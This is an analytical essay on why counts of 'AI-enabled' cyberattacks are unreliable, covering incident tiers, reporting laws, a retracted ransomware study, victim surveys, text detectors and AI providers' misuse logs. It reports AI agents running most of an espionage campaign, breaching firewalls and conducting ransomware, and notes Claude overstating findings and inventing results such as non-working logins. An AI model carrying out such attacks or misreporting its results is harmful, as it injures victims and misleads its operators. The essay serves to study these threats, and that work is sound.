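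New Zealand's agency, also called the NCSC, uses six categories too, and its figures show why grading is still useful. In the last quarter of 2025, it placed 887 incidents in the lowest category, 76 in the next three and none in the top two (*Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025*). In the next quarter, it recorded three highly significant incidents, the first since the 2021/22 financial year (*Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents*, 2026). Three more incidents would have been hard to notice in an ungraded total of nearly a thousand.

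Counting incidents by tier still gives only a rough idea of harm. Incidents within a tier can differ enormously in cost, and few can have cost as much as the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which had direct costs of about £196 million. Tiers also miss harm spread thinly across many victims. If AI let criminals take £20,000 each from 5,000 small firms that they would otherwise have left alone, the added harm would be £100 million, about half of Jaguar Land Rover's direct costs, but probably none of the attacks would count as nationally significant.

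A foiled attack is difficult to grade. Constantin describes one on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off power to 500,000 people. Its effects were minor, but we may learn more from it about what attackers can now do than from many successful attacks.

The British agency expects its numbers to rise soon. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes its head, Richard Horne, as warning of a "real prospect" of such a rise because attackers can now find and use old weaknesses on a far larger scale. Officials point to the surge in flaws that software makers are finding and fixing, while experts have not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that use them. (Dougherty had put the doubling of reported flaws in 2001 partly down to more people looking for them. Today AI does much of the looking.)

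Horne's warning is a forecast, unlike Fortinet's explanations of its scan counts, but a rise in the incident count in 2027 wouldn't confirm the reason he gives. Britain is spending £60 million on the first phase of a national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks. If those agents detect break-ins that organisations used to miss, the count will rise for that reason too. If they mostly block attacks, the count may fall even as attackers benefit more from AI.

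### What a duty to report does to the count

As of November 2026, only federal civilian agencies in the United States have to report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and everyone else reports voluntarily. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns after large attacks such as the one on Colonial Pipeline.

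The duty doesn't apply until CISA issues a final rule, and CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still there on November 10. Starks (2026) reported in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that separate rules with a 72-hour limit are nearly ready for those contractors.

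The European Union is further along with mandatory reporting. Its NIS2 directive requires organisations in many sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Member states had until October 2024 to write this into national law, but many were late, so the duty took effect at different times in different countries. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted, also requires makers of digital products to report severe incidents and any flaws attackers are already using, starting on September 11, 2026.

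None of this reporting is designed to measure AI's contribution. CISA introduced a more detailed form in November 2026. It covers whether an incident involved malicious software, deception of staff, hacking or an insider, and it classifies the attackers' behaviour using a standard catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. Mascellino mentions no question about AI when describing the changes. NIS2 requires reports to include an incident's severity, impact and likely cause, but not whether AI was involved, though national forms may go further. Even if a form included a question about AI, a victim who sees a criminal log in with a stolen password usually can't tell whether AI helped to steal it.

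CIRCIA could multiply the number of reported incidents even if attacks don't increase. The rule may cover more than 300,000 organisations, according to *Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure Delayed to 2026*. Suppose that one in a hundred of them has a qualifying incident each year, which makes 3,000 incidents, and that a tenth of these are reported voluntarily. CISA then receives 300 reports. If mandatory reporting raises the share reported to 70%, CISA receives 2,100, seven times as many. If AI also increases the real number of incidents by 10% that year, reports rise to 2,310, almost eight times the original number, but AI accounts for only 210 of the 2,010 additional reports.

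The real jump could be smaller. Key parts of the law's scope depend on the final rule, as Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) points out, and many comments on the draft asked CISA to narrow it. Overlapping reporting duties could instead raise the totals. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* warns that a utility may owe reports on the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own definition and deadline. Anyone who adds up the agencies' totals would then count that incident several times.

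A duty to report should improve the figures after a few years. If most organisations comply and the definitions don't change, a smaller and steadier share of incidents will go unreported, so a change in the count will be more likely to reflect a change in attacks. But the figures from the first years will be nearly worthless for comparison with earlier ones, and those years will probably coincide with rapid progress in AI.

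### Why keep the totals at all?

Some figures are poor measures of harm but good measures of workload. A response team has to answer its mail whether attackers, journalists or a new law prompted it. The CERT Coordination Center seems to have taken this view, because it kept publishing its email count after it stopped publishing its incident count. It handled 552,320 emails in the first nine months of 2004, more than in all of 2003. The NCSC's count of 337 cases is similarly useful for deciding how many specialists it should employ.

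Reports can also give early warning, even when they are incomplete and unrepresentative. In 2003 the center published an advisory on flaws in a component of Microsoft's software. Two weeks later, according to CERT/CC, organisations began to report widespread scanning for those flaws and attacks that used them, and the center issued a second advisory. A few dozen reports of the same unusual activity within a few days can be enough to justify a warning. CISA hopes its new form will help it recognise when seemingly separate incidents belong to one campaign, which it can do without knowing how many other incidents went unreported.

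## How does an attack come to be counted as AI-enabled?

Official incident reports rarely record whether the attackers used AI. Figures for "AI-enabled" or "AI-driven" attacks therefore come mostly from security companies and researchers, who use at least four rules for applying the label. The same attack can count as AI-enabled under one rule but not another.

Suppose a criminal group breaks into the furniture importer's network after an employee opens a fraudulent email. A year earlier, one member of the group had a chatbot translate a ransom note, and a researcher wrote about it. Anyone who labels attacks based on who carried them out will count this one as AI-enabled, even if nobody in the group used AI this time. The importer's IT manager may say in a survey that AI was involved because the email was so well written. Investigators may search the network and find no sign of AI, and a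 statistical detector may or may not flag the email's text.

| Basis for the label | What the count measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker is known to use AI | Attacks by groups on a list | Includes attacks in which AI played no part |
| The victim believes the attacker used AI | Victims' beliefs | Victims seldom see how attackers work |
| An analyst found traces of AI | Attacks with traces that survived | Misses AI use that leaves no trace |
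| A detector flagged the text | Text that resembles a language model's | Flags some human writing and misses some AI writing |

Even a perfect label would give only the prevalence of AI use, which can be high when uplift is zero.

### The attacker is known to use AI

The claim that AI is behind 80% of ransomware attacks comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). Two of the four authors were at MIT's Sloan business school and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. They counted 2,811 ransomware attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to eight groups that they described as using AI. They applied this label to whole groups, so every attack by a listed group counted as AI-driven.

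| Group | Attacks | Source the paper cites for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web article calling the group "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | CISA advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security firm's post on how it stopped the group's ransomware |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security firm's page about an attack on one company |
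| FunkSec | 74 | Security firm's research on "AI-powered ransomware" |

(The figures for ALPHV and BlackBasta are the other way round elsewhere in the paper, which doesn't affect the total.)

With so few groups, a single wrong label can change the result a lot. If LockBit didn't use AI, the number of AI-driven attacks falls to 1,457 and their share to 51.8%. If RansomHub didn't either, the share falls to 32.3%.

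The evidence for the labels looks thin. For four of the groups, which account for three quarters of the supposedly AI-driven attacks, the paper relies on CISA advisories without identifying what in them shows that the groups used AI. The article on Akira is a forecast about 2025, so its headline is not evidence about the 314 attacks counted before then. Judging by their titles, only one of the eight sources, the one on FunkSec, is about a group already using AI, and FunkSec accounts for 2.6% of all the attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* accepts that FunkSec probably used AI to help develop its ransomware, but treats the case as isolated.

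The denominator is also a problem. Siegel and colleagues present 2,811 attacks as the total recorded in 2023–2024, but that number is exactly the sum of their 2024 figures for ten "AI associated" groups, the eight above plus Play and Medusa. The total therefore seems to cover only those ten groups in one year. If so, 80.83% is the eight groups' share of the attacks by all ten, and it doesn't show what share of all ransomware attacks these groups carried out. Counting Play and Medusa would have given 100%. The yearly figures also offer little support for the "dramatic surge" in attacks that the paper describes, because the ten groups' total rose by only 2% from 2023 to 2024.

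The paper's wording also claims more than its method supports. In the body, the attacks "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", but in the executive summary AI "drives" them. The press repeated the stronger version. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had powered the 2,272 attacks and that criminals were deploying AI systems able to run whole campaigns by themselves.

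Security researchers who follow these groups rejected the paper. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and said this was untrue of groups he monitors. Marcus Hutchins wrote that the paper in effect counted any group "known to use AI for anything in any capacity", and never explained how even that was known. He had also tracked many of the groups and said they did not use AI.

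Both men also pointed out that some of the paper's examples were long defunct. Beaumont mentioned Emotet, malware that he said hadn't existed for years. The paper also calls WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, AI-powered. None of these is among the eight groups in the count, so removing them wouldn't change the 80.83%. But if self-spreading software from 2017 counts as AI-powered, nearly any modern attack probably would too.

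As outside observers, Beaumont and Hutchins can't be sure that no member of a criminal group ever asked a chatbot for help, so they can't show that the true share was zero. They didn't need to, since the burden was on the study to show that the groups used AI. Beaumont also argued, as quoted in *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, that firms that respond to break-ins still found the usual ways in, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is good evidence that AI had not changed how criminals got in, but weaker evidence that it hadn't helped them at all.

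MIT Sloan took the paper down later in 2025. Siegel told reporters that an updated version was coming, and said the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". Techzine reported a possible conflict of interest, because two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. No revised version seems to have appeared. None is listed among the recent publications in Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's year-end *Newsletter #61* (2025) or on the program of the group's June 2026 conference, *Cybersecurity and the Next Wave of AI Systems* (2026). Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, an MIT Sloan article that promoted the findings, now has a note saying that the paper "is being updated following recent reviews".

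The paper also shows how a general count of attacks can be relabeled as a count of AI-enabled ones. Siegel and colleagues state that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by over 1,000% since 2022. Their source is a press release from the security firm SlashNext, which announced a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT. That figure covers phishing emails in general, and its only connection to AI is the starting date. Phishing complaints to the FBI showed no comparable rise.

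More recently, the security company CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025. In *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, Palmer (2026) describes this as a near doubling of "AI-enabled cyber-attacks", but an AI-enabled adversary may also carry out attacks without AI. Palmer doesn't report how CrowdStrike decides that an adversary is AI-enabled, or whether it used the same list of adversaries for both years.

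If the list of groups known to use AI grew, the count could rise even if the attacks didn't change. Suppose a company tracks 100 groups, each of which makes ten attacks a year. In the first year its analysts know that ten of the groups use AI, so they count 100 attacks by AI-enabled adversaries. In the second year they learn that another nine do, so they count 190. The count has risen by 90% although no group attacked more often, and the nine may have been using AI all along.

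Keeping the list fixed would remove this effect but leave another. Analysts pay most attention to the busiest groups, so they are more likely to notice AI use there than in a group that is fading away. A list of known AI users will therefore contain a disproportionate number of growing groups, whose attacks would have increased anyway. To learn about AI's effect, CrowdStrike would have to compare these groups with equally active, equally well-studied groups that didn't use AI.

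### The victim believes the attacker used AI

Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) found that 84% of ransomware attacks "weaponized AI in some way". Semperis, which sells protection for the systems that control who can log in, surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in 2026 at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families*).

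CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) leaves it unclear whether the 84% is a share of attacks or of victims. The headline gives it as a share of attacks, but the first sentence refers to attacks "experienced by 84% of surveyed victims". The difference matters because 69% of the organisations had suffered more than one successful attack in the previous year. Suppose every victim had been attacked twice, and each attack had an independent 60% chance of involving AI. Then 84% of victims would have experienced at least one attack involving AI, and the headline would overstate the share of attacks by 24 percentage points.

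What counts as weaponizing AI is also uncertain. Semperis reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" ransomware attack, and that 44% of victims said attackers had exploited their own AI agents or systems. Semperis describes these as the two ways attackers use AI, and the two figures add up to exactly the headline 84%. This may be a coincidence, but if the headline figure was built this way, more than half of it consists of attacks on AI that the victims had installed themselves. Such attacks may be a serious problem, but they are a risk of companies adopting AI and could happen even if no attacker had an AI model.

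Proofpoint, which sells email security, asked ransomware victims whether AI had made a difference. In its *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65% "confirmed AI use made the attack more effective". Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026) used the more accurate verb "said". The survey covered 953 security staff in 12 countries, according to the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch's *日本企業の7割がランサムウェア感染の経験あり、支払っても約4割が追加要求に直面* (2026). Only about 70% of the Japanese companies had been infected, so the 65% comes from fewer than 953 respondents.

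Taken literally, Proofpoint's figure is about uplift, but no victim saw the same attack without AI. An employee who clicked on a convincing email can't tell whether they would also have clicked on a clumsier one, and employees clicked on many clumsy emails before 2022.

Even simple use of AI is hard for a victim to recognise. The importer's staff can see the email, the login records, the locked files and the ransom note, but not the criminals' computers. A fluent email in the right language could come from a language model, a competent writer or a template that criminals have passed around for years. In Proofpoint's survey, 40% of respondents said the attack got past their defences because the first message looked legitimate. People who have read that AI removes spelling mistakes may assume that an email without any was written with AI.

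Embarrassment may also lead respondents to blame AI. They work in security at companies that criminals broke into, and an attack by advanced AI is easier to explain to a board than an unpatched server. We don't know how strong this effect is. Some respondents may have had good evidence, for example from an outside investigation, but neither survey's headline figure separates them from those who guessed.

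Surveys of victims disagree even about how attackers got in, which victims can establish more easily than whether AI was used. Proofpoint found that 47% of attacks began with a malicious link, the most common way in, though Infosecurity Magazine describes the 47% as attacks that involved such a link at any point. SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026), on another survey, quotes a comment that 79% of attacks start with identity, meaning the misuse of logins, and that this is nearly double malicious email and phishing combined. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since an attack in which a criminal sends a link to steal a password and then logs in with it could be counted either way. Still, login records and saved emails usually contain some evidence of how an attacker got in, but rarely any of who or what wrote the email. If surveys differ this much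 on how attackers got in, their figures for AI use deserve little trust.

Both surveys also leave out attacks that failed. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, it will be more common among successful attacks than among attempts, so a survey of victims will overstate how widely criminals use it. The FBI's AI category for complaints has the same basic weakness because it depends on what victims report.

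### An analyst found traces of AI

Investigators sometimes find direct evidence that an attacker used AI. In May 2026 the security company Sophos discovered about a dozen AI agents at work inside a customer's network (Sophos, *AI Security 2026*, 2026). An attacker was running them through a commercial coding assistant to write and test malicious software. The agents produced nearly 80 components and saved the result of every test. The attacker later used the software to steal data and deploy ransomware.

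Sophos could see that AI was used, what it was used for, and roughly what it changed, which is more detail than any survey could provide. The methods weren't new, but the AI agents did in days what would have taken a person weeks. That is close to evidence of uplift, at least in the attacker's working time, but it doesn't show whether the same attacker would have carried out the same theft a month later without AI.

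Investigators can also find malicious software that calls on a language model while it runs. CrowdStrike observed this in LameHug, which a Russian state group used to spy on targets in Ukraine. AI was undoubtedly involved, but CrowdStrike's researchers concluded, as Palmer reports, that LameHug "did not demonstrate a meaningful increase in effectiveness or sophistication" over traditional malware. LameHug would therefore count fully towards the prevalence of AI-enabled attacks, even though it shows hardly any uplift from AI.

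Often the only evidence that an attack used AI is the style of its code. ZeroFox (2026), a threat intelligence company, judged several scripts found on an attacker's machine to be partly AI-generated. It also noted that the recorded test output didn't necessarily support a claim of success, so a tool written partly by AI may not work. Judgments based on style will probably become less useful as ordinary programmers write more of their code with AI, since attackers reuse that code.

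Investigators found so much in the Sophos case because the attacker did the development work on a network they could search. If the agents had run on the attacker's own computers, Sophos might have seen only the finished software. Many other uses of AI, such as choosing whom to attack, translating messages, or working out how much a company can afford to pay, would leave no trace on the victim's machines.

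We can put numbers on how little it means to find nothing. Suppose we think there is a 60% chance that criminals used AI in a particular attack, and that AI use leaves a recognisable trace on the victim's network one time in twenty. Investigators search and find no trace. The chance that the criminals used AI is now:

> (0.60 × 0.95) ÷ (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40) = 0.57 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 59%

So the search has lowered our estimate by about one percentage point. If AI left a trace nine times in ten, the same result would have lowered it to 13%. The one-in-twenty trace rate is invented, and nobody seems to know the real figure. It surely varies with the type of use, from high for malicious software that calls a model to close to zero for a translated email.

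If analysts make few false identifications, the number of attacks with traces of AI use is a lower limit on the number in which attackers used AI. It is a poor guide to the trend because the share of AI-enabled attacks in which investigators find traces can change. Investigators will find more traces as they learn to recognize what an AI agent leaves behind, and attackers will leave fewer as they learn to remove them. The cases found also overrepresent careless attackers and experimental software.

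AI companies can see criminals using their models, which investigators on a victim's network can't. Anthropic, for example, examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related misuse. But AI companies usually can't see what happened to the victims.

### A detector flagged the text

Researchers can also run a large number of malicious emails through a *detector*, a program that estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote a text. Detectors make mistakes in both directions. The *false-positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags, and the *detection rate* is the share of AI-written texts that it correctly flags. The flagged share of a collection of emails is therefore a mixture:

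> Flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives a correction:

> True share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 14% of emails, with a false-positive rate of 4% and a detection rate of 84%. The true share of AI-written emails is then (14 − 4) ÷ (84 − 4), or 12.5%. Out of 1,000 emails, AI wrote 125, and the detector flags 105 of them. People wrote the other 875, and the detector flags 35 of those, making 140 flags in all. A quarter of the flags are wrong, but the total is only 15 too high, because the 20 AI-written emails that the detector misses offset more than half of the 35 false alarms.

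Malicious emails from before November 2022 are a good test of a detector's false-positive rate. Language models existed by then, but few criminals can have been using them to write emails, so nearly every flag on an old email is a mistake. Old malicious emails are also a better test than newspaper articles or student essays, because a detector might behave quite differently on those than on fake invoices.

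The method assumes that the false-positive rate has stayed the same since 2022, but it may have changed. Criminals could have moved to more formal messages that the detector tends to flag, or people may have begun to write more like chatbots. The detection rate is even harder to measure because it requires texts known to be AI-written. Researchers usually have to generate these themselves, with models and instructions that may differ from the criminals'. The detector is more likely to miss text that a criminal has edited or generated with a newer model than it was built for.

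These uncertainties can matter more than the flagged share itself:

| Flagged share | False-positive rate | Detection rate | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 4% | 84% | 12.5% |
| 14% | 8% | 84% | 7.9% |
| 14% | 12% | 84% | 2.8% |
| 14% | 4% | 50% | 21.7% |

When few emails are AI-written, a small error in the false-positive rate can double or halve the estimated share of AI-written emails. If the detector flags 3% of emails and the false-positive rate is supposed to be 4%, the formula gives an impossible negative share, so one of the rates must be wrong or the sample too small.

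Mass mailings can also distort the flagged share, because a single detector mistake can affect many emails. If one template makes up a tenth of the collection and the detector wrongly flags it, the flagged share rises by ten percentage points. Researchers can instead count each distinct message once, but then an email sent to five people counts as much as one sent to five million.

A detector also can't distinguish an email that a model composed from one that a person wrote and a model translated or polished. Legitimate senders use models in these ways too, so it would help to run ordinary business mail from the same months through the same detector. If the share flagged as AI-written had grown equally fast in malicious and ordinary mail, criminals would be adopting AI at the same pace as everyone else.

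Researchers can measure a detector's errors and correct for them, which is a big advantage over the other ways of labelling attacks. In principle the same correction would work for victims' answers. Suppose 84% of victims say that the attackers used AI, and that victims of attacks with AI say so 95% of the time. The true share of attacks with AI is then 76% if half the victims of attacks without AI also say so, but only 27% if 80% of them do. The Semperis and Proofpoint figures come without these error rates, but a survey company could estimate them by showing security staff the records of attacks from 2021, with the dates removed, and asking whether AI was involved.

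## What do AI and cloud companies' misuse records show?

When criminals use a hosted AI model, the company that runs it can see what they asked for and what the model did. If the group that broke into the furniture importer had used Claude, Anthropic could read the group's instructions and, if Claude was working as an agent, the commands it ran. The importer and its investigators see almost none of this. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* compares six sources of information about AI in attacks and ranks providers' logs first for clarity and detail.

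The logs contain less about what happened to the victims. They do show some thefts, because an AI agent carried them out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But the logs don't show whether a victim paid a ransom, how long it had to shut down, or what a buyer did with the stolen records. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't observe propaganda campaigns once they go live.

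Logs also don't show what would have happened without the model. Anthropic's definition of uplift covers both a boost in capability and the added harm, but its evidence is mostly about capability. Its investigators judge that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, which is plausible. To estimate the added harm, we'd also have to know whether a gang that couldn't hire those people would have given up, attacked fewer victims or bought access from somebody else. It could also have used another company's model, in which case the uplift from Claude might be close to zero even if the uplift from AI as a whole was large.

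### Three operations, each a count of one

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirms "a handful" of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

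If people did only 10–20% of the work, and Claude's share replaced human work one for one, the same team could have done five to ten times as much as without it. The real gain was probably smaller. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as logins that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. The group also relied mostly on standard tools that anyone can download, and with a state's resources it could have automated some of the work without Claude. Harm may not have grown in proportion to the work either, especially since most of the targets kept the attackers out.

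Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Anthropic named no victims and included no technical indicators that other companies could look for in their own records. It inferred the AI's share, 80–90%, from the speed and pattern of requests, but didn't say whether that is a share of commands, tasks or hours. It also found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams, which means much of the harm may have come later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

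Amazon documented the second operation without any provider's logs, because the attacker had left plans, tools and victims' data on a server that anyone could read. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write tools and generate commands. AWS gives no percentage for the share of the work AI did, but says the attacker relied on it extensively in every phase.

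The confirmed harm is hard to judge from the number of devices. Some of the 600 devices belonged to the same organisation. The attacker stole complete sets of login data from several victims and went after their backups, which criminals often do before a ransomware attack, but AWS doesn't report that any ransomware followed. The attacker mostly failed against well-protected targets and moved on. At least one retelling also left out Amazon's uncertainty about whether the attacker was one person. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) kept it, but the host of the FBI's podcast *Ahead of the Threat* spoke of "a single actor".

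CJ Moses, who had blamed generative AI for the jump in Amazon's honeypot count, also wrote this account, with much better evidence. The disagreement is about how much of the result to credit to AI. Every firewall had its login page open to the internet, a weak password and no second login step, and criminals could test passwords automatically long before they had chatbots. AWS argues that this scale would previously have taken a much larger and more skilled team. Jason Bilnoski, an FBI official on the podcast, similarly said that AI was making existing attacks faster, larger and more accessible rather than creating new ones. Even so, other criminals would probably have got into some of these firewalls eventually, so that part of the harm isn't uplift.

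The third operation, JadePuffer, hit a single victim in late June 2026, and the security company Sysdig made it public in early July. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026) reports that an AI agent handled the attack from the first search of the victim's systems to the ransom note. The agent ran more than 600 pieces of code and once fixed a failed step in 31 seconds. A person still chose the victim, set up the servers and apparently supplied one important login. CyberScoop also mentions evidence that several models took part, citing the agent's access to four AI companies' keys while it searched the victim's systems, but the agent may have been stealing those keys rather than using them.

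*JADEPUFFER* (Paganini, 2026) describes the harm as an encrypted database and destroyed data. Aaron Walton of Expel, another security company, doubted that the operation was as impressive as the headlines suggested. He pointed out that a human directed the model and seemed unskilled, having kept no keys for unlocking the data (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). Walton also told the news site Axios that the AI may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*). If he is right, the victim couldn't have recovered the data by paying, and the attacker couldn't have collected the money.

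The attacker's incompetence makes uplift more likely. Sysdig thinks somebody with no ransomware skills could now run such an operation. If this attacker had none, nearly all of the harm was uplift. But if they could have rented an ordinary ransomware kit and used it on the same victim, hardly any of the harm was uplift. The victim might even have been better off with the ordinary kit, since criminals who want to be paid usually keep the decryption keys. We can't tell from the record of the attack which of these is true.

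A tally would count each of the three operations once, although one was aimed at about 30 carefully chosen targets, another got into more than 600 devices, and the third destroyed one company's data.

### Scoring accounts instead of counting them

Anthropic has tried to do better than a tally by scoring the people behind the accounts. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score, which is the sum of three parts:

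- *Threat*, up to 35 points, covers how clear the person's intent was, how skilled they seemed and how they tried to avoid detection.
- *Vulnerability*, up to 35 points, covers how far the model could help with the harm requested and how risky the interface was. Coding agents and programmatic access score highest because they can automate actions. (The word normally refers to a weakness in the victim's systems.)
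- *Impact*, up to 30 points, covers the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement.

The score separates accounts that a tally would treat as equal. The 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum of 100, against an average of 46.8. The group used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, compared with 16 for the median account, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30, so counting techniques would not have singled it out. It stood out because its AI agent linked many stages of an attack together by itself. The campaign isn't an independent test of the score, though, because Anthropic published the method about seven months after disclosing the campaign.

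Security specialists traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead because they wanted to know which accounts deserve defenders' attention. In one of their examples, a criminal has built working malicious software with Claude but has no known victim yet. Multiplying would give this person a score of zero, and Anthropic would learn about the danger only after somebody was hurt. In their other example, a beginner who accidentally creates something dangerous with a coding agent would also score zero, because there was no intent.

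Three invented accounts show the difference. For the product, each part is first divided by its maximum.

| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Strong tools, no known victim | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| B. Middling throughout | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0.22 |
| C. Like B, with half the impact | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 0.11 |

Accounts A and B have the same sum, although only B has had any impact. C has half of B's impact, so its product is also half of B's, but its sum is only a sixth lower. Harm behaves like a product, as in Anterola and colleagues' formula. So if the average score rises from 40 to 50, we can't conclude that harm rose by a quarter, or even that it rose at all. Guru and colleagues themselves describe the scores as a measure of how concerning a case is, not as a prediction of whether an attack will succeed.

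The study's main finding is a rise in the share of accounts with at least medium risk, from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The accounts' behaviour changed less than their scores. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Some work inside victims' networks became 6–9% more frequent, while tool-building fell by 12%. If many accounts start just below the medium-risk cut-off, a slight rise in scores can greatly increase the share above it.

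The sample is also unusual because Guru and colleagues picked accounts for which they had enough detail, and people who hand long, complicated jobs to a coding agent leave more detail than people who ask a few questions. Next year's sample may look worse even if attackers do nothing new, because Anthropic has since tuned its detection to catch the behaviour that goes with high scores and should therefore find more high-scoring accounts.

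### What makes the ban totals move

Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year, for any reason. It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), and the next figure was 37% lower. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million, almost eight times as many as in the half-year before (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals |
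|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Very few of these bans can have much to do with cyberattacks. The scoring study covers a whole year, but its 832 accounts equal less than 0.06% of the bans in the second half of 2025 alone. Until mid-2025, Anthropic described the total as accounts banned for breaking its Usage Policy. Since then, its description has also included breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. The total could therefore include somebody who used Claude for homework from an unsupported country. Anthropic may have counted such bans all along, so the new description doesn't necessarily explain the rise.

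The appeals suggest that Anthropic banned a broader range of accounts in 2026. It reversed about one in ten of the bans that users appealed, three times the rate of the previous half-year. More lenient reviewers could also have raised the rate, but if the extra bans had all been of obvious criminals, we'd expect a smaller share of appeals to succeed. The number of bans also depends on how many people use Claude and how many accounts each abuser opens. A spammer who signs up again after every ban can add hundreds to the count. Neither the fall in bans in early 2025 nor the eightfold rise is good evidence of a change in how useful Claude is to criminals.

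OpenAI counts networks, meaning groups of accounts that it believes belong together. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. That number depends on how many cases OpenAI investigates and chooses to publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) added two more in June 2026. One network posted comments against American data centres, the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and most of the posts that OpenAI found got little or no response. Each network adds one to the count, the same as a campaign that broke into government agencies.

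Google's recent reporting is more descriptive. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a shift to the "industrial-scale application" of generative models by attackers, a phrase that readers can't compare across reports as they could a number. The report draws on Google's investigations of break-ins as well as on Gemini's records, so Google can see more of some attacks than a company with only model logs. For the first time, Google had also found an attacker whose tool for exploiting an unknown software flaw had, it believed, been developed with AI's help. The attacker planned to use the tool widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by finding the flaw first. A count of detected attacks would add one for this case, although it may have caused no harm and could have caused a lot.

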